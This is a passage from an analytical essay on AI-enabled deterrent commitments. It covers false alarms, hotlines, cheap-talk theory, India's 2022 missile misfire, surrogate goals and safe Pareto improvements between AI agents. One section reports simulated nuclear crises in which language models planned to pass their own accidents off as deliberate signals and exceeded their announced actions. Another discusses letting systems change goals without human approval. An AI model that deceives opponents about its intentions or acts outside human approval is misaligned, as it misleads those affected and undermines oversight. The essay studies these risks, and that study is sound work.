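| Which channel? | Mainly the existing hotline | A new direct channel, with no public details of its staff |
| What must the recipient do? | No duty to believe the message or hold fire | No public rule |

An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

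A duty to report one's own incidents also depends on knowing about them. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, so if the victim had been Chinese, the American government could not have reported it any sooner. The 1971 rule would fit this case better because it would let the victim report the intrusion first and ask for an explanation.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November under Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, who had also led the September round. Neither government appears to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

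### A human in every major operation

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the rule from that interview. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The second would leave smaller operations to machines, since it requires only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

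VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese account is vaguer than Bessent's. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Joe Biden reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

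It is therefore unclear whether China has accepted the rule Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

For a committed AI policy, the meaning of "involved" matters most. If a person has to approve each response after the trigger, the threat is a bluff again unless that person has a separate reason to approve. If a person's advance approval of the policy is enough, a fully automatic response would comply with the rule, and the rule would not prevent a response to a false alarm. A government wanting both a credible threat and a good reputation would have reason to prefer the second reading.

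### Can a message between governments stop a machine?

All these channels carry messages between governments, and a committed system may respond before anyone reads them. Kosygin's first message took 12 minutes, which would be too slow for a system that responds after ten. The delays of 12 hours in 2001 and 48 hours under the Chinese procedure would be too long for almost any automated response.

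The response would therefore have to wait at least as long as it takes to send a query, find someone who knows the facts and get an answer back. Such a wait is safe only if the other side can't use it to disable the system, so it would suit a threat to impose sanctions or cut off a rival's access to a service better than a threat of nuclear retaliation.

The message also has to reach whatever controls the response. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew. An AI system could receive such notices directly, in a fixed format with a cryptographic signature, and compare them with its alarm. A notice might give the time, path and identity of a test flight, for example. If these matched the alarm, the system could suspend its response until a person had examined the notice.

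If a company owns the system, the message has to pass through more parties. A foreign developer that discovered an accident would have to tell its own government, which would tell the company's government, which would tell the company. Each step adds delay and another chance that someone will withhold the message. Companies could share their own channel for incidents that don't involve weapons, though they might then have to reveal weaknesses to competitors.

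The owner must also have arranged in advance for the message to have some effect. If the code has no escape clause and nobody holds an override, even a prompt and truthful explanation cannot stop the response. But an official who could cancel the response at will would accept almost any excuse. A safer arrangement would let the message delay the response only briefly, and would cancel it only if evidence arrived that met the escape clause's conditions.

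The system also needs a rule for unanswered queries, as it does for late evidence. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a government may still be deciding what to say or may not have noticed its own accident. Even a government that knows of an accident may not use its hotline. India did not use its hotline with Pakistan when it accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into the country in 2022.

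A receipt would help with some of these cases. Suppose an innocent party answers in time after 60% of false alarms, and its answer settles the matter. A system that carries out its threat whenever it gets no answer would then do so by mistake in 0.8% of periods instead of 2%. If a duty officer can get one more hour by acknowledging the query, and innocent parties then answer in time after 90% of false alarms, the rate falls to 0.2%. A violator would also acknowledge the query to gain the hour, so each alarm should allow only one extension. Otherwise, a violator could keep asking for more time until the committed side gave up.

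## When is a claim of accident believed?

When a missile crosses a border or an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the accused government will probably call it an accident, whether or not it was. Such a claim is cheap talk if making it carries no penalty and nobody can check it. Suppose that before hearing the claim, the committed side thinks an accident and a deliberate violation are equally likely. If 95% of innocent parties and 95% of violators claim an accident, the claim should leave the committed side's estimate of the chance of an accident at 50%.

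Other facts can be far more informative. Suppose the missile turns out to have no warhead, which is true of 90% of accidental launches but only 5% of attacks. The estimated probability that the launch was an accident then rises to about 95%, even if the accused government says nothing.

### How much can words convey?

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Under standard assumptions, the sender in equilibrium reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

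Suppose an AI agent has damaged a company's network, and only the agent's owner knows how badly. The harm could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The company wants to impose a penalty equal to the harm, while the owner wants the penalty to be 10 lower. If the company believed exact figures, the owner would understate them, so the company can't trust them. But the owner can credibly say whether the harm was above or below 70. The company then imposes the average harm for that range, which is 35 if the harm was below 70 and 85 if it was above. An owner whose agent did exactly 70 of harm wants a penalty of 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85. With less harm the owner prefers 35, and with more harm the owner prefers 85, so the owner has no reason to lie in either case. If the owner wanted the penalty to be 25 or more below the harm, the company couldn't trust even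 this rough report.

A rough report isn't possible in the standing example, because the response is all or nothing and a violator wants to avoid it as much as an innocent party does. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that at one extreme, where the sender and receiver want the same action in every situation, the sender can reveal everything, while at the other, where one's gain is always the other's loss, messages convey nothing.

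Once a threat has been triggered, both sides want to cancel the response whether or not the violation was an accident, so a claim of accident changes nothing. Their interests conflict earlier, when the other side is deciding whether to cross the line, because a policy of accepting every such claim would let every violator avoid the response.

Many claims of accident fall somewhere between cheap talk and evidence that a party can withhold but can't fake, because a lie may require forged records or cause trouble later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and such evidence as the two ends of a continuum.

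### When talking still helps

Even cheap talk can prevent escalation if both sides want to avoid it but fear each other. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all governments prefer that neither side arms, but would arm if they expected the other to. A few would arm regardless.

Fear of the few governments that always arm can spread. Suppose 1% always arm, and another 4% arm if they see at least a 1% chance that their opponent will. Now 5% will arm, which is enough to alarm a further group, and so on. In some cases the only equilibrium is one where an arms race is certain, although hardly any government wanted one.

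If the governments can exchange messages first, and those that always arm are rare enough, the chance of an arms race can fall almost to zero. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, governments send different messages even though they all want their opponents to stay unarmed. The most aggressive and the most peaceful send a friendly message. Those in between care most about doing whatever their opponent does, so they send a hostile message, which makes the opponent more likely to arm but removes any doubt about what the opponent will do.

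Baliga and Sjöström add that cheap talk cannot solve a problem caused by an imperfect warning system. Cheap talk helps when governments are unsure of each other's preferences, but not when striking first brings a large advantage. A hotline message such as "we don't want a war" may therefore keep a frightened government from escalating after a false alarm, but it can't show that the alarm was false. A friendly message may also be insincere. In 1935, Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep it.

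A government can also lose credibility by lying. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that deal with each other indefinitely. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while and is less likely to get what it wants. States therefore have a reason to be honest, which makes their messages worth believing.

The standing example shows roughly how long that loss of credibility has to last. Suppose the committed side believes claims of innocence until it catches a lie. A party that nobody believes suffers the response to every false alarm and loses an average of 0.8 per period as a result. A violator gains 10 by crossing the line and lying about it. If the committed side always discovers the lie later, 13 periods of disbelief are enough to make the plan unprofitable. If it discovers only half of all lies, disbelief has to last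 25 periods.

A party that often needs to be believed therefore gains more from honesty. If false alarms occurred in 10% of periods instead of 2%, three periods of disbelief would be enough to deter lying. A company whose AI agents keep causing minor incidents has a strong reason to report them truthfully, while a government that expects only one crisis has little to lose by lying in it.

The accused party can also support its claim with an act that the committed side can check, such as standing down the forces near the line. Suppose an innocent party loses 2 by standing down, but a violator loses 12 because it also gives up the 10 it gained. If the policy cancels the response only after a stand-down, a violator ends up 2 worse off than if it had never crossed, while an innocent party loses 2 instead of 40. The stand-down works much like compensation, and nobody has to determine intent. It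 fails if the violator can keep its gain, for example by copying secret files before it withdraws.

### A system that takes no messages

Schelling pointed out that being unable to receive messages can be an advantage. He imagines two parachutists who have landed apart and have to find each other. If one announces by radio that he is staying where he is and that his receiver is broken, the other has to do all the walking. A threatener that can't be reached can gain a similar advantage, because nobody can talk it out of responding.

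An owner could build an AI system that cannot receive messages once the trigger has fired. If claims of accident contain no information, a system that responds to them deters no better than an owner who never bound itself. The unreachable system is then the better choice whenever binding is worthwhile, which in the standing example is when H is above 0.6. It also cannot receive late offers to settle.

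But the owner would also lose true information, like Norway's notice to Russia about its 1995 rocket launch. A better design would accept only inputs that the system can check, such as signed flight notices. The other side would have to know this before a crisis, or it might use the available minutes to write an apology instead of sending a log that the system can check.

Closing the system to ordinary messages also gives up the reassurance that Baliga and Sjöström describe. If two rivals run unreachable systems and an accident sets one off, the systems may keep retaliating after both governments have said they want to stop.

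### India's missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan. India had not warned Pakistan and did not publicly explain the launch for two days. The Pakistani military said its air force detected the object inside India at 6:43 p.m. (Indian Defence Industries, *Accidental Firing of BrahMos*, 2022). According to the military's account in *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, published by the Pakistani think tank CASS, the missile flew 70 to 80 kilometres within India, turned suddenly towards the border and flew another 124 kilometres inside Pakistan at up to three times the speed of sound. At that speed, the flight over Pakistan would have taken little more than two minutes.

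The missile was unarmed. It landed at Mian Channu, in Punjab province, where it damaged civilian property but killed nobody.

| Date in 2022 | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Fires the missile | Tracks it and does not fire back |
| 10 March | Makes no public statement | Makes the incident public and protests to India |
| 11 March | Blames a technical malfunction during maintenance and orders an inquiry | |
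| Late August | Dismisses three air force officers for departing from procedure | Rejects India's findings and demands a joint investigation |

India and Pakistan have a military hotline, but Pakistani officials said that India sent no word through it or any other channel. Unnamed Indian sources told a reporter that India had informed Pakistan before the Pakistani military held a press conference on 10 March, but they would not say when or at what level. CASS is not a neutral source, but it fairly points out that India's official statements mention no such contact.

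Gluck (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan*, notes that Pakistan condemned the launch but did not appear to threaten retaliation in public. India did not publicly claim the launch was an accident until 11 March, so that claim can't explain why Pakistan held its fire on the first evening. Pakistan's officers could see that a single missile had come down without a warhead, missed every military target and killed nobody, and that no second missile followed. Pakistan's restraint probably owed more to these observations, because few governments would open an attack that way.

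But the restraint was not guaranteed. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that India's own government later told a court the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation".

India's explanation also changed. In its statement of 11 March, quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, India called the incident "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction. But according to Indian defence sources cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, someone would have had to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes to launch the missile. In August, Janes reported that the Indian Air Force blamed three officers who had departed from standard procedure.

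A government that names a cause within two days and replaces it five months later gives its adversary a reason to doubt its next explanation. The change doesn't show that India lied in March, when its inquiry had barely begun. Within minutes, India could have sent a safer first message saying that the missile was unarmed, no others would follow and the cause was not yet known.

Dismissing the three officers was a signal that required more sacrifice than an apology, but the sacrifice fell mainly on the officers themselves. A government that had ordered the launch could have dismissed them too. A joint investigation would have been more convincing because Pakistan could have examined the evidence itself. Pakistan's Foreign Office argued that India should accept one if it had nothing to hide.

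An AI system committed to retaliating if any missile crossed the border would have done so long before India said anything. A system that waited for the impact and retaliated only if the missile exploded would have held back even without an explanation from India. That rule would suit a limited threat better than a nuclear one.

India couldn't show that the launch was an accident by destroying the missile in flight either. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the BrahMos apparently has no self-destruct mechanism, unlike India's nuclear-armed missiles. Pakistani radar could have detected an explosion over Indian territory, which would have been better evidence of an accident than a telephone call.

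### How people judge excuses

A leader who cancels a threat may also have to explain the decision to voters. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the approval a leader loses by backing down, and it can serve as a revocation cost. In 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz published a survey experiment in which Americans judged a president who had made a threat and then backed down. Respondents disapproved of him less if he said that new information had changed his mind. Researchers who later repeated the test got the same result, and also found that new information was a better excuse for dropping a threat than for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict.

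Voters might therefore supply the unequal revocation cost that a threat with an exit needs, low after an error and high after a violation.

However, voters may accept excuses that have nothing to do with error. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which Americans judged Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Both Trump and Obama could reduce public disapproval of backing down by saying that it was "in America's interest". Even Democrats, who doubted Trump's credibility, accepted this justification from him.

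A leader can give that excuse after any trigger, real or false. If it works equally well in every case, the audience cost no longer separates errors from violations. An honest account of a false alarm would then help the leader no more than a vague appeal to the national interest. But both experiments measured reactions to imagined events, and voters who had lived through a real violation might be harder to satisfy.

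Wargames suggest that casualties also affect how people react. Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play out crises in which an adversary shot down an aircraft, and the players escalated less when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a crew. These were deliberate attacks, so the games don't show whether anyone would believe a claim that an autonomous weapon had malfunctioned. But the results fit Pakistan's restraint after a missile that killed nobody, and they suggest that restraint depends less on a believable excuse when nobody has died.

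### How language models treat accidents

In Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises, played by AI models, any action at or above the level of nuclear signalling had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the crises. The model responsible could explain the accident in a public statement, but both models moved at the same time, so its opponent had to choose its next move before reading the explanation.

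In several cases, the models planned to exploit the accident instead. Claude reasoned in one game that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". GPT-5.2 thought an accident might make its opponent believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini planned to use the same impression to hold on to territory. These are selected passages, so they don't show how often a model admitted an accident or how often its opponent believed it. But they do show a reason to keep quiet that the theory so far has left out, since a party that benefits from looking reckless may prefer its accident to pass for a deliberate act.

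The games also recorded whether each model did what it had announced.

| Model | Actions that matched the announcement | Opponents' ratings of "not credible" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% |

Claude's average combines very different results for minor and serious actions. It kept its word in 84% of low-level actions, but went further than it had announced in 70% of mid-level actions and 60% of high-level ones. Its opponents could see this in their record of recent turns, but Payne found that they failed to adapt.

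In Sartori's theory, a record of truthful messages in past disputes makes the next message believable. A party could exploit this by reporting its small accidents truthfully for years so that others will believe it when it falsely calls a large violation an accident. A committed policy that scores an adversary's honesty should therefore give little weight to incidents in which the adversary had nothing to gain by lying.

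The models also rarely took steps that could have made an explanation believable. Payne gave them eight ways to concede or withdraw, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever used one. They returned their forces to the starting line in 6.9% of their actions. After an opponent used nuclear weapons or threatened worse, they de-escalated only 18% of the time.

Payne's rules may partly explain this reluctance. The side that escalated further gained territory, and in one scenario the players were told that backing down would drive their allies away. Players might have withdrawn promptly more often in a crisis that rewarded it.

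The two worst accidents each ended the game on the turn it happened, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain. In both games, an accident made GPT-5.2's chosen action more severe and led to all-out nuclear war. In one, it had chosen several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Other experiments suggest that the choice of model matters. Payne describes a 2025 study he wrote with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini punished defectors and exploited cooperative players, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when hostile opponents exploited them. Payne also cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly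 more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

None of these simulations shows how a deployed system would treat a claim of accident. Payne's models played fictional leaders from written prompts, with no real sensors, no staff to consult and no real consequences. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly and that newer models may behave differently. A committed policy might also contain no language model, and its treatment of excuses would then depend entirely on what its designers had written.

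An owner could learn more by testing its own system on invented incidents, half of them accidents and half violations disguised as accidents. The owner could then estimate how many violators could avoid the threatened response by claiming an accident, though only with excuses the testers had thought of.

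## Can the harm of a mistaken response be reduced without cancelling the threat?

If nobody can tell a real accident from a faked one in time, the committed side can still choose a less harmful response. In the standing example, reducing the other side's payoff by slightly more than 10 is enough to deter it, so the original reduction of 40 is larger than necessary. If a substitute reduced the other side's payoff by 15 and the committed side's by 5, each false alarm would reduce their combined payoff by 20 instead of 70.

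Both sides are better off with any substitute response that still deters and harms each of them less than the original. If the substitute causes a loss of 15 to the other side and 5 to the committed side, the average loss from false alarms falls from 0.8 to 0.3 per period for the other side and from 0.6 to 0.1 for the committed side.

An innocent party still loses 15 from each mistaken response, and the smaller response leaves less margin for error. If crossing turns out to be worth 16 to the other side, a response of 15 will not deter it, though one of 40 would have. With a response of 15, an escape clause could also excuse only about a third of violations before the threat failed, compared with three quarters under the original response of 40.

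Reducing the committed side's own loss from a mistaken response does not weaken the threat, because that loss plays no part in deterrence. A designer should therefore look for ways to reduce that loss first.

### The same decisions with less damage

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how both sides' systems behave that leaves neither side worse off, however the systems would otherwise have behaved. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a representative, who either demands the desert or refrains. In the table, the first number in each pair is country 1's payoff.

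| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also leave their armies at home and send only their leaders. The payoffs would be the same, except that if both countries made competing demands, each would get 1 instead of going to war. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so neither representative would disarm alone.

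Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat two competing demands as if they were still worth −3. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have started a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3.

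This requires assuming that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't require predicting how often they will make demands. If each makes them a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in 16, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

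Two sides that leave their decisions to AI agents could take a similar approach to a threat. The committed system would carry out a harmless substitute for the threatened action, and the other side's agent would treat that substitute as a loss of 40. The threat would deter the agent as strongly as before, but a false alarm would do no real damage to the agent's owner.

But the other side's owner knows that the substitute is harmless. If the owner can take the decision back from its agent, it can cross the line, gain 10 and lose nothing, so the threat no longer deters. The arrangement therefore has to bind that owner as well as the committed side.

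### Surrogate goals

A threatened party can also redirect threats without a joint agreement, by giving its AI agent a surrogate goal. This is an extra goal meant to attract threats that would otherwise target something the party values. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can threaten to make the sphere instead. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses, the worst result is a harmless sphere.

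The odd diameter keeps the goal from affecting the agent's ordinary decisions. Threateners should also find threats against the sphere about as attractive as threats against the agent's life. If they find them more attractive, the agent invites extortion, and if less, a threatener may punish the change by attacking what the agent originally cared about.

This balance is hard to achieve because making a sphere is legal and murder is not, and because the price of platinum may change. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, adds that a threatener may know much better than its target how much carrying out either threat would damage its reputation.

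The committed side also has to believe that the other side's agent cares about the new goal. In the standing example, a violator might falsely claim that its agent dreads seeing the committed side burn money, then cross the line anyway. If the committed side had accepted the claim, it would have replaced an effective threat with an ineffective one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests compensating the committed side for this risk by reducing what it loses when it carries out the surrogate threat. For example, it might lose 25 by burning money instead of 30 by responding as before.

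Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat burned money this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent spreading them. They wanted a model to give in to both versions equally often.

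Asking the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a three-step method did much better. The first prompt had the model check whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, the second had it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and the third had it respond to the rewritten version. The third prompt didn't mention surrogate goals, so the model couldn't reason that burning the money would do no real harm. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) was about as good at making the model respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones, but the three-step method had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

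These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, so they don't show how well current models would do. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions against doing so. The three-step method also works by keeping the agent from considering that the threat is harmless, but the agent's owner can't forget that it is.

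### Paying an outsider instead of destroying value

A payment can preserve the other side's real loss without the waste. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 9. Every other outcome is worth a combined 6 to them.

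Two drivers playing Chicken commit in advance that if both dare, they will take an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, then jointly pay 24 to whoever holds a security they sold before the game. Each still ends up with −9, the same as in a crash, so their reasons to dare or swerve don't change. They split the money from the sale. If each dares one time in six, the security pays out one time in 36, so it is worth two thirds.

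In the running example, whenever the trigger fired, the other side would pay an outsider 40 and the committed side would pay 30. Crossing would still leave the other side with −30. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the right to these payments is worth 1.4 per period. If the two sides sell the outsider that right for 1.4 and split the money equally, the committed side gains an average of 0.1 per period instead of losing 0.6, and the other side loses 0.1 instead of 0.8.

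The payment to an outsider also removes the weakness of a joint override, which is that both sides would use it after a violation to save the 70 that the response destroys. The payment destroys nothing, so if the two sides cancelled it, the outsider would lose whatever they saved and the three would gain nothing as a group.

However, the outsider now earns 70 from every false alarm and so has a strong reason to forge one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider cannot influence the game, which would be hard to guarantee. Both sides would also have to deposit the money in advance, and two hostile governments may not agree on who should hold it.

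Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for safe Pareto improvements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements substantially more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on an improvement, because they could then fight over who gets the gains.

### Programs that renegotiate

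Two adversaries may never sign a joint agreement, so it matters whether each would choose a safe Pareto improvement on its own. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who each submit a program that can read the other's code before acting. Each player chooses the program that looks best given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the other player.

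In their Scheduling Game, two AI assistants try to agree on a time for a meeting.

| | Player 2 picks slot 1 | Player 2 picks slot 2 | Player 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player expects the other's program to demand its own favourite slot but give way to a program that never yields. Both then submit programs that never yield. Player 1's program picks slot 1 and player 2's picks slot 2, so the players don't meet.

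A renegotiation program adds a second stage to such a default program. The table follows the algorithm line by line.

| Lines | What each program does | In the Scheduling Game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether the other program also renegotiates | Both do |
| 2 | Works out what the two default programs would do against each other | Slot 1 against slot 2, so 0 each |
| 3 | Compares the improvements that the two programs propose | Both propose slot 3 |
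| 4 | If the proposals match, plays its part in the improvement | Both pick slot 3 and get 1 each |
| 5–6 | If they differ, takes its default action | Not needed |
| 7–8 | If the other program doesn't renegotiate, runs its default program against it | Not needed |

If renegotiation fails, the program does what its default would have done. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player therefore expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as with the default alone, as long as the player is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

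The players could still disagree at line 3, for example if player 1 proposed slot 1 and player 2 proposed slot 2. A second algorithm therefore has each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise, both programs follow their defaults.

With this algorithm and similar assumptions about beliefs, each player gets at least its worst efficient payoff. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Meeting in slot 1 or slot 2 is efficient, and each player gets 1 from the slot it likes less, so the guarantee is (1, 1). Player 1 can safely accept (1, 1) without rewarding player 2 for being stubborn, because player 2 would also get 1 by giving in and meeting in slot 1.

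The set has to depend on the other player's program. If player 1 always included (1, 1), the rule might pick it against an opponent who would have accepted something better for player 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that this guarantee can't be improved. The players could average 2 each by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2. But if each expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round of renegotiation, each will concede very little. They may then end up with only 1.01 each, even after many rounds that all made both better off.

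### Does a cheaper conflict invite bolder demands?

The guarantee would help two systems with incompatible commitments. In the standing example, such commitments leave the other side with −30 and the committed side with −H − 30. Without side payments, the efficient outcomes are no crossing, which gives both sides 0, and an unanswered crossing, which gives the other side 10 and the committed side −H. The worst efficient payoffs are therefore 0 for the other side and −H for the committed side. The systems could get these payoffs if some response took away the other side's gain of 10 without hurting the committed side. Each side would then be 30 better off than under the incompatible commitments.

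But a threat can't rely on this fallback to deter, because a violator would end up with 0, the same as with no crossing and no false alarm. Suppose the other side thinks there is a 30% chance that the committed system won't respond. Crossing is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 30 = −18. If the fallback replaces the response, crossing is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, and the other side crosses.

The proof excludes this case by assuming players are certain they won't be punished for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would treat a renegotiation program worse than its default if both act the same way towards them. Their view is reasonable when two assistants are arranging a meeting, but a deterrent threat works by making the other side afraid of the default.

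The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the danger to moral hazard, because parties that expect a milder conflict may make higher demands. Its main answer is participation independence, which requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had refused to take part. Under this rule, the committed system would soften its response only if the other program's code showed that it would have crossed the line even without the fallback.

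This rule still leaves a loophole. An owner could build a program that always crosses, and it would qualify for the fallback even if the owner would have built a more cautious one had it known there would be no fallback. The Center therefore also considers foreknowledge independence, which requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part. For example, an agent fails this test if it demands 60% from everyone but would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge. The Center finds the argument for this stricter rule less clear, and checking compliance would require finding out why an owner designed its program as it did.

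It may help if an owner gives its agent a surrogate goal first and then lets the agent set the demands. The agent will treat the token loss as real, so it has no reason to take more risks. An owner that sets the demands first already knows that a conflict will do it little harm, so it may take more risks.

The Center also identifies a flaw in the second algorithm, which it credits to Lukas Finnveden. The algorithm offers its fallback to any program of the right type, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to solve this, but the Center has not confirmed this formally. Agents may also base their demands on crude facts about a counterpart, such as whether it uses safe Pareto improvements at all. An agent willing to renegotiate could then face tougher demands even if its code penalises them.

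All of this depends on code that both sides can read and recognise. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that programs which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will treat a slightly different version as hostile. Rivals would therefore need a shared template, although they might have written their systems years apart. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) offers a less demanding approach, in which the parties make promises that others can verify afterwards. That could work for a promise to stay disarmed, but a broken promise about a single devastating response would be discovered too late.

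Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that readable code may also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. If the other side has no such program, lines 7 and 8 apply, and a false alarm leads to the full response.

### Waiting, and responding in stages

A system can also delay the full response until somebody has checked the alarm, provided that the response would still do enough damage to deter. Suppose the other side can gradually move its assets out of reach, so that the damage starts at 40 and falls by 5 a day. A response after three days still inflicts 25, but after six days it inflicts only 10, which is too little to deter. The system can therefore wait if checking takes three days. If checking takes nine days, as it did for OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, a response that waits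 for the check would come too late to deter.

The committed side can wait longer if its means of responding keeps its value. A deposit that the other side has already handed over will still be there after nine days, but a vulnerability in the other side's network may not be.

A staged response does part of the damage while the check is under way and stops if the alarm proves false. For example, the committed side might cut off a service for 20 days, reducing the other side's payoff by 2 a day and its own by 1.5. After a violation, the total losses are the usual 40 and 30. If somebody disproves a false alarm on the third day, the losses are only 6 and 4.5. If this happens with 90% of false alarms and the rest run the full 20 days, the average losses per false alarm are 9.4 and about 7.

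A staged response gives the owner 20 chances to back out instead of one. After three days, the owner could still save 25.5 by stopping, whether or not the violation was real. Each day's action therefore has to happen automatically unless the evidence required by the escape clause arrives. The response also shouldn't end as soon as a violator withdraws. A violator that keeps its gain of 10 and leaves after one day has lost only 2, so the cut-off has to last at least six days.

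Reversible responses reduce the harm further. A system could freeze 40 units of the other side's money for a month and destroy it only if nobody had proved a mistake by then. An innocent party that cleared itself in time would lose only the use of its money for up to a month. Publishing a rival's secrets or hitting a target with a missile can't be reversed.

But during the month the money is frozen, the other side can try to bribe or pressure whoever can release it. It may also retaliate, since in its view an innocent party has just lost access to 40. The committed side should therefore explain beforehand how the freeze works and what evidence would end it.

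### Commitments that stay open to revision

An owner may commit to a response and later discover a better one. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AI systems or their developers will hastily make crude commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements later. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans.

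Baumann discusses the same problem for surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal may want to remove it to avoid threats, so it has to commit to keeping its new goals. But he acknowledges that ruling out any further change could be a mistake, because there may be good reasons for a change that nobody has discovered yet.

However, leaving a way out of a commitment can invite exploitation. The Center describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Like Schelling's buyer and seller who bargain by letter, they notice too late that their demands conflict. They could agree to drop their demands if they discovered that they were incompatible. But each might then expect the other to exploit this agreement by demanding more, and so prefer to stay bound.

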